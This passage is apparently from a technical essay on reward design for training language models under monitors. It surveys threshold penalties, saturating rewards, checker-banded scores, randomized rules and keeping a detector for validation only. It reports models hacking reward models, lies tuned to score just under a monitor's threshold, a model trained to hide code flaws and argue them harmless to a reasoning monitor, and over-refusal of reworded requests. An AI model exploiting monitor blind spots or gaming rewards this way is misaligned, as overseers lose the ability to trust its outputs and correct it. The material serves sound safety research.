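| 30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

Making the penalty ten times larger moves the model's score only 0.09 further from the threshold. A model with more consistent scores can stay much closer to the threshold and be caught less often. Under a graded penalty, the score doesn't settle near a threshold like this. If the penalty is larger than the reward for misbehaving, it pushes the score all the way down, and if it is smaller, it doesn't hold the score back at all.

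Many of the successful lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers.

Economists have measured the same effect in tax records. A notch is an income level at which the total tax bill jumps. Suppose people pay 5% on incomes up to 400,000 rupees and 7.5% of their whole income above that. Someone who earns 400,000 keeps 380,000, while someone who earns 405,000 keeps about 374,600. Anyone who earns between 400,000 and about 410,800 would take home more by earning exactly 400,000.

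Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, studied notches of this kind in Pakistan. They found a large, sharp cluster of taxpayers just below the cut-offs and fewer than expected just above. Yet most taxpayers who would have kept more money after tax by earning less did not respond. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, or obstacles that keep people from adjusting. They conclude that notches are inefficient because they cause large changes in behaviour even among people who respond only modestly to ordinary tax rates.

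### When a harsh cut-off is nearly ideal

The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that a severe penalty below a threshold can, in theory, be an almost perfect incentive. An employer sees a worker's output but not the effort behind it, and output also depends on luck. If luck follows a normal distribution, extremely low output is much stronger evidence of low effort than slightly low output. The employer can therefore reserve punishment for extreme failures, which a diligent worker almost never has.

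In each row below, one extra unit of output lowers the worker's expected penalty by 1, with luck having a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut-off below normal output | How often a diligent worker is punished | Size of the penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 226 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 670,000 | 0.19 |

The incentive is the same throughout, while its average cost to a diligent worker falls slowly towards zero.

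This scheme breaks down if the worker can see the running total and adjust. Suppose the employer applies the cut-off to a whole year's output, with luck independent from month to month, and places it two standard deviations below the expected total. The employer sets the penalty so that an extra unit of output in January is worth 1 to the worker. By December, a worker whose output is on track can't realistically miss the cut-off, so an extra unit is worth almost nothing. For a worker right at the cut-off, it is worth about 26. If pay is proportional to output, an extra unit is worth the same in every month, whatever happened before.

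Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave conditions under which a linear scheme is the best one available. They assumed that exponential utility describes the worker's attitude to risk and that luck is normally distributed. They explained the result partly by noting that a worker with many options can exploit a complicated rule. A good rule must also work in many circumstances, which favours a simple one. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, obtained similarly simple contracts without either assumption by requiring the incentive to be strong enough in every situation, not only on average.

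### Which of these assumptions fit a trained model

The argument about many strategies applies well to language models, because a model can write an answer in an enormous number of ways and training can find the ones that a rule overlooks. The point that reward is flat within the threshold also applies.

The argument about adjusting over time doesn't apply when a monitor judges each answer separately, because the model has no running total to exploit. It would apply if an agent were allowed a certain number of suspicious actions per task and could keep count, since an agent with no flags so far would have little reason to avoid its first flag.

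Workers dislike uncertain pay, and much of the theory is about compensating them for it. The policy gradient maximizes average reward regardless of how much the reward varies, so the model needs no such compensation. This seems to favour Mirrlees's scheme, which relies on a rare, huge penalty.

But GRPO mostly removes the severity that the scheme depends on. If the flag is the only source of differences in a group, dividing by the standard deviation makes a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 3,000 equivalent. If other rewards differ too, a huge penalty shrinks their effect. In a group of 16 with seven correct answers worth 1 and nine wrong ones worth 0, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by about 2. If one wrong answer also receives a penalty of 225, the gap between the right answers and the other wrong ones shrinks to about 0.02. Rare penalties are also hard to learn from, because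 a penalty affects training only when the model samples a flagged answer.

The frictions also differ from those in taxation. A taxpayer may overlook a rule, which a training algorithm doesn't do, but a model can't control its score exactly. The spread of its scores, $\sigma$, keeps it away from the threshold, and this effect weakens as training makes its behaviour more consistent.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

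Pass-or-fail grading rewards a model for guessing when it is unsure. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models keep inventing facts after training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting doubt.

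They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the rule in the prompt. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This still leaves a threshold, but on the model's confidence, where the developer can choose it openly. Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no factuality reward, which gave full marks for "I don't know", in effect set $t$ at 1.

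A proper scoring rule removes the threshold on confidence. It is a way of scoring stated probabilities in which the best strategy is to state the true one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and used the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward simplifies to

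$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward for any answer by stating confidence $q = p$. That reward is $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence, and −0.60 if it claims to be certain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess earns 0.20 on average in both cases.

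Without the correctness term, the Brier score would give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence a reward of 0, which beats the −0.09 that an honest answer with a 90% chance of being right earns on average. If the correctness term stays but a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right still earns less on average than a deliberately wrong one.

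Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds of reward and measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (the training task) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
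| Six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics (trained separately) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, because the other model had never practised stating its confidence. A fairer comparison is with a second full-sized model trained to predict when the first is right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks. Training with the new reward still gave slightly better results, with one model instead of two. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained with the new reward still had a high error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers.

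This reward combines a yes-or-no check of the answer with a smooth score for the stated confidence. The smooth part is hard to exploit because a program compares that confidence with the actual result. It would be much easier to exploit if a learned judge decided which answers were right.

### Verdicts that flip on a small change

Near a threshold, a trivial difference can reverse the outcome. If the judge is a little inconsistent, this can happen even when the answer stays the same. When an answer's average score is exactly at the threshold and the judge's errors are symmetric, two readings of it give different outcomes half the time. If the errors are normally distributed, this falls to 27% when the average is one standard deviation from the threshold and 4% when it is two.

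Rewording a request can change whether a model answers it. OpenAI long trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. A strict cutoff works especially badly in fields such as biology and computer security, where a general explanation may be harmless but detailed instructions dangerous. Wherever developers set the cutoff, they either block legitimate questions or let some dangerous answers through.

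Safe completion, the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing however helpful it is, while a minor one has an intermediate value. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal or pointing to a safe alternative, so a bare refusal earns little.

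Multiplying the two scores also lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. A fully compliant reply with $h = 0.6$ scores 0.60, but a slightly non-compliant one with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ scores 0.63. The smooth reward can favour a minor violation that a strict threshold would have ruled out. OpenAI kept a strict rule for users who clearly state an intention to cause harm, where the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

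Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Replies rated safe, refusal training | Replies rated safe, safe completion | Refusal training judged more helpful | Safe completion judged more helpful |
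|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In the matched pair, safe completion also cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers considered clearly unsafe. Safety, as scored by an automated grader, improved most on requests with unclear intent, where a threshold on the request should do worst. On openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the new model was slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. The remaining failures were generally milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

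The automated grader's helpfulness scores are less informative because it had instructions to give any bare refusal the lowest mark. The matched pair also doesn't isolate the effect of a smooth reward, because safe completion simultaneously changed what the grader examined, which examples the model learned from and how it was rewarded. Judging replies instead of requests might have produced much of the improvement even with a yes-or-no safety score.

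The later paper *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests a model answers and those it refuses, but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive. This can reduce the harm a mistaken refusal does to the user, but a small change in a request's wording could still decide whether the model refuses.

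## Designs between a full slope and a single threshold

A developer may want some guidance from a monitor's score without the full pressure to exploit its errors. Two compromises are clustering a judge's scores and replacing a length limit with a ramp. Several other designs keep part of the slope or use it for only part of the job.

### Rewards that level off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. They take a reward model's score $r$ for a new answer, subtract the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer the model wrote before reinforcement learning, and use

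$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the new answer is better than the old one. An earlier transform, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ and sets the reference near the top of the old answers' scores, at the 85th percentile. The table shows how both behave as an answer moves ahead of its reference.

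| Lead over the reference | Sigmoid reward | Its slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 |

At high scores, the sigmoid and log-sigmoid are almost identical. For very bad answers, the log-sigmoid still strongly rewards improvement, while the sigmoid gives them all about the same reward. Both reduce what the optimizer gains from a higher score, but neither hides any information, because anyone can convert the reward back into the score.

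Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy gradient method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict rewards. After one pass through the data, they had a language model compare the trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and the second column shows scores out of 10 on a chat benchmark.

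| Reward | Win rate | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

With the raw score, the model answered a request for slides on chip design with a nearly meaningless string of grand technical words. Clipping the score did no better, probably because the limits move with the running average, so the ceiling rises with the model's scores. A ceiling fixed at 5 points did reduce hacking.

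Plain rescaling did nearly as well as the sigmoid, even though its slope doesn't shrink at high rewards. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the reward small compared with the KL penalty, which has the same weight in every row. Raising that weight tenfold also improved the win rate. The sigmoid's advantage was clearest in a second pass through the data, when the win rate fell with rescaling but held up with the sigmoid.

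The experiments also included a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which is close to a threshold. Its slope at the start of training was about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. The model learned slowly at first, then began hacking after the reward had jumped.

A saturating reward can still favour a hack. If a good answer has a lead of 4 and a hack has a lead of 8, their sigmoid rewards differ by only 0.018. But the KL penalty in these runs had a weight of 0.005, so the best policy multiplies the hack's odds relative to the good answer by $e^{0.018/0.005}$, or about 34. The sigmoid also levels off late. The reward model's estimates matched the judged win rates only up to about 0.8, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation experiments, a reward of the same form led to hacking sooner than a yes-or-no version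 did.

GRPO undoes much of the saturation because it rescales the rewards in each group. Four answers with leads of 4, 5, 6 and 8 have sigmoid rewards between 0.982 and 0.9997, yet their advantages are −1.63, +0.03, +0.65 and +0.96. With raw scores, the last answer would get +1.52. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which they attribute to the lack of a critic that large rewards could destabilize. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the raw score and ended near 62% on the sigmoid, while DPO reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw score ended slightly ahead of the sigmoid.

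They acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best model found during a run, and that it mostly lengthens the period in which a developer can stop training and still have a good model.

### Scores confined by a checker

When a program can check answers, a developer can let its verdict decide which answers rank higher and use a reward model only to separate answers with the same verdict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. For each prompt, they divide the answers into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. If $s$ is an answer's reward-model score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores with the same verdict, the reward is

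$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it accepts the answer,} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no reward-model score can give a rejected answer a higher reward than an accepted one. The team used $\alpha = 0.05$ for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for the rest.

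They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy on tests with easily checked answers and on tests that need a language model to compare the answers.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
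| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely. Without that weighting, accuracy on the easily checked tests was 60.8%, so the bands account for more of the gain than the weighting does. The averages on those tests come from repeated sampling of answers and don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

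Adding the two signals worked much less well. Tao and colleagues tried giving the checker 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight. Accuracy on the easily checked tests was between 55.9% and 58.7%, no real improvement on the checker alone. On one hard-to-check test, the sums reached at most 61.4%, compared with 73.2% for HERO. A weighted sum lets a large enough reward-model score outweigh correctness. If the sum uses raw scores, a wrong answer that the reward model scores 10 points above a right one wins even when the checker has 90% of the weight, because $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$ is more than 0.9. Leads of that size are plausible, since in one run that used the reward model alone, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to almost zero.

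The bands give less protection when every answer has the same verdict. Here are two groups of four, with evenly spaced scores within each verdict:

| Group | Rewards | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two accepted, two rejected | 1.05, 0.95, 0.05, −0.05 | +1.09, +0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
| All rejected | 0.05, 0.017, −0.017, −0.05 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Training reinforces a rejected answer in the second group more strongly than the best accepted answer in the first. Narrowing the bands would not change these advantages. The reward model therefore determines the whole update on the problems that the model being trained can't yet solve.

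In these experiments, ranking only the rejected answers helped on balance, raising accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check ones. This may be partly because the checker rejects many right answers. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based checker the team examined accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of the right ones, and a reward model can rank some of those near the top. The reward model was also fairly good. In groups with both accepted and rejected answers, it ranked an accepted answer above a rejected one 79% of the time on average. A weaker reward model, or a longer run against the same one, could lead to hacking instead.

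### Rules that respond less steeply

The theory of strategic behaviour offers a different argument for a gentler slope: data become less informative when more depends on them. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who sees a number $x$ and wants to estimate a hidden quality $\eta$. A search engine, for example, sees a website's text and wants to know how relevant the site is. The designer announces a ranking rule $Y = bx + b_0$, and each site owner responds by inflating the number:

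$$x = \eta + m b \gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the owner's skill at gaming the rule and $m$ is how easily anyone can game it. A steeper rule causes more gaming. Because owners differ in skill, the designer can't simply subtract the inflation.

Suppose $m = 1$, and quality and skill are uncorrelated with variances of 1. With the best choice of $b_0$, the average squared error is

$$(1 - b)^2 + b^4.$$

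The first term is the cost of responding too little to real quality, and the second is the cost of rewarding skill at gaming.

| Rule | Slope $b$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1 |
| Fit the data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1 |
| Refit until the rule stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.289 |

A designer who refits ends up with the best prediction from the data that the current rule produces. A slightly flatter rule produces better data because it reduces gaming, and this gain outweighs the tiny loss from using the data a little less than fully. With the slope set at 0.59, a new regression on the data would give 0.74, so the designer has to commit to keeping 0.59.

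Refitting may not converge. A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) starts with a rule that puts a weight of 3.04 on one behaviour. After people learn to fake that behaviour, refitting cuts its weight to 0.06 and relies on other behaviours. People then fake those, and the next refit raises the weight back to 3.11. The squared error under gaming swings between about 620 and 4,300, compared with 0.27 for the original rule when nobody games it.

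For a monitor, $\eta$ could be how honest an answer is and $\gamma$ how well its wording exploits the monitor. But Frankel and Kartik's designer only wants accurate estimates, and effort in their model never improves the real quality, whereas a trainer wants the penalty to improve behaviour. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, too weak a penalty left most of the cheating in place. Frankel and Kartik's advice therefore fits a score that a developer uses for ranking or auditing better than it fits a penalty. And if the monitor supplies the only reward, GRPO's rescaling cancels the flattening.

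### When noise in the verdict helps

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a random verdict can be more accurate than a fixed one. In its smallest example, half the applicants have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have a value of 2 and are qualified. An applicant gains 1 unit of utility from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking a 2. If the rule accepts every 2 and no 1, all the unqualified applicants fake a 2, and the rule is right half the time. Accepting everyone or no one is also right half the time.

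Now let the rule accept every 2 and half of the 1s, at random. Faking a 2 raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody gains by doing it. The rule is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. In general, if $f(x)$ is the chance of acceptance and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$, nobody has a reason to move as long as

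$$f(x') - f(x) \le c(x, x').$$

Braverman and Garg prove that, under mild conditions on costs, some rule of this kind is best if the designer counts qualified applicants' effort as a loss.

Randomness isn't always necessary for accuracy. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 100, applicants qualify at 50, and each point of improvement costs a third of the prize. A fixed threshold of 52 then sorts everyone correctly, because unqualified applicants would have to spend at least the whole value of the prize to reach it. Qualified applicants at 50 and 51 still have to make a pointless improvement. A random rule increases accuracy when the designer can't raise the threshold far enough, as in the example with only two values.

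It also helps little when faking barely lowers the reward. If faking lowers the reward by $c$ in that example, the best accuracy is $(1 + c)/2$, which is 55% at $c = 0.1$. A language model can often reword an answer with almost no loss of task reward. The KL penalty can discourage this. If the reference model gives the disguised version a thousandth of the original's probability, the best policy still produces the original more often as long as the disguise raises the reward by less than $\beta \ln 1000$. This limit is 0.35 at $\beta = 0.05$ but only 0.007 at $\beta = 0.001$.

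A random rule is unstable if the designer can abandon it. Once nobody fakes anything, a strict threshold on the true values would be more accurate, and people who expect the designer to switch to one will start faking again. Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the features themselves, because the designer can't remove it later. A developer can commit to a random monitor more easily by writing it into the training code. Over a whole training run, though, random flags amount to a graded penalty, in this case with a limited slope.

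### One monitor for training and another for acceptance

Keeping a monitor out of training removes its slope from the gradient. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which discarding failed models raises the share of aligned ones from 10% to 50%. The post also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, which works. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence on a poster, so people who speak no French look up the translation and pass.

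In terms of odds, with $A$ for aligned and $T$ for passing the test,

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

Discarding failures leaves the first ratio on the right unchanged, at 9 in this example, while training against a test that is easy to fool pushes the ratio towards 1. But a weak validation test helps little when few models are aligned to begin with. MacDermott notes that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A model would have to pass seven such tests, all with independent errors, for that chance to exceed one half.

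The argument depends on developers drawing each new model afresh, but real developers learn from failures. MacDermott concedes that validation in practice is partly a search. Repeated validation can weaken the result in at least three ways.

- **Patching instead of restarting.** In the example, 10% of models are aligned and 81% are misaligned and fail. Suppose the developer adjusts each failed model until it passes, and an adjustment is five times as likely to hide the problem as to cure it. One sixth of the 81% end up aligned, so the aligned share of accepted models is $10\% + 13.5\% = 23.5\%$, less than half of what restarting achieves. Patching is better only if at least 49% of the successful patches are real cures.
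- **Choosing the highest score.** Suppose one model in a thousand is misaligned and gets a perfect score, and no other model does. If the developer accepts the first model that passes, the chance of getting such a model is 0.6%, however many failures came before. If the developer trains 100 models and takes the best, it is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Full training runs are too expensive for this, but checkpoints from a single run are cheap.
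- **Testing ideas that share a flaw.** If all the developer's ideas work or none do, each failure is evidence against all of them. A model that passes at the first attempt is aligned with a probability of 50%. After one failure this drops to 10%, and after two to 1.2%.

Restricting what the developer sees, as the Ladder mechanism does for leaderboards, can limit the first two but not the third, because the third problem lies in the ideas. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues more generally that attempts by the same community are unlikely to be independent.

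The reply also argues that training on a test can be worthwhile even if it ruins the test. In MacDermott's example, training would have to raise the share of aligned models above 50%, since the ruined test would add nothing. If the test keeps some of its value, the share doesn't have to rise as much. For example, if training raises it to 40% and leaves aligned models three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 67% probability of being aligned. Training on a test may help most early on, before a model is capable of faking the result. A test that can only reject a model is worth much less if the developer can afford only one training run.

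A validation monitor also needs different blind spots from the training monitor. A new probe of the type used in training may share the same ones, although such probes still worked in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment with more varied monitors, in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws in code. When the monitor had access only to the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also had access to the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. With both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed. Both monitors were used in training, so the result shows that their blind spots differed, but not that either would have worked as a final check. A direct test would be to train against one monitor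 and measure how well the others catch the remaining misconduct.

The table compares the designs. For the last three, the support is mostly theoretical.

| Design | What the optimizer learns | Where the edge lies | What it has been tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating reward | The score, with little to gain from raising it once well ahead | No sharp edge; the slope fades above the reference answer | Dialogue training with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters (Fu and colleagues) |
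| Score within a checker's bands | The verdict, and a ranking of answers with the same verdict | Between accepted and rejected answers | Mathematics training with two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters (Tao and colleagues) |
| Flattened rule | The score, at reduced weight | None | A mathematical model (Frankel and Kartik) |
| Randomized rule | One random verdict per attempt, and the acceptance rate over many attempts | None if acceptance rises no faster than the cost of faking | Mathematical models with a single feature (Braverman and Garg) |
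| Monitor kept for validation | Nothing during training, then one verdict per finished model | At the standard for acceptance | A worked example (MacDermott) |
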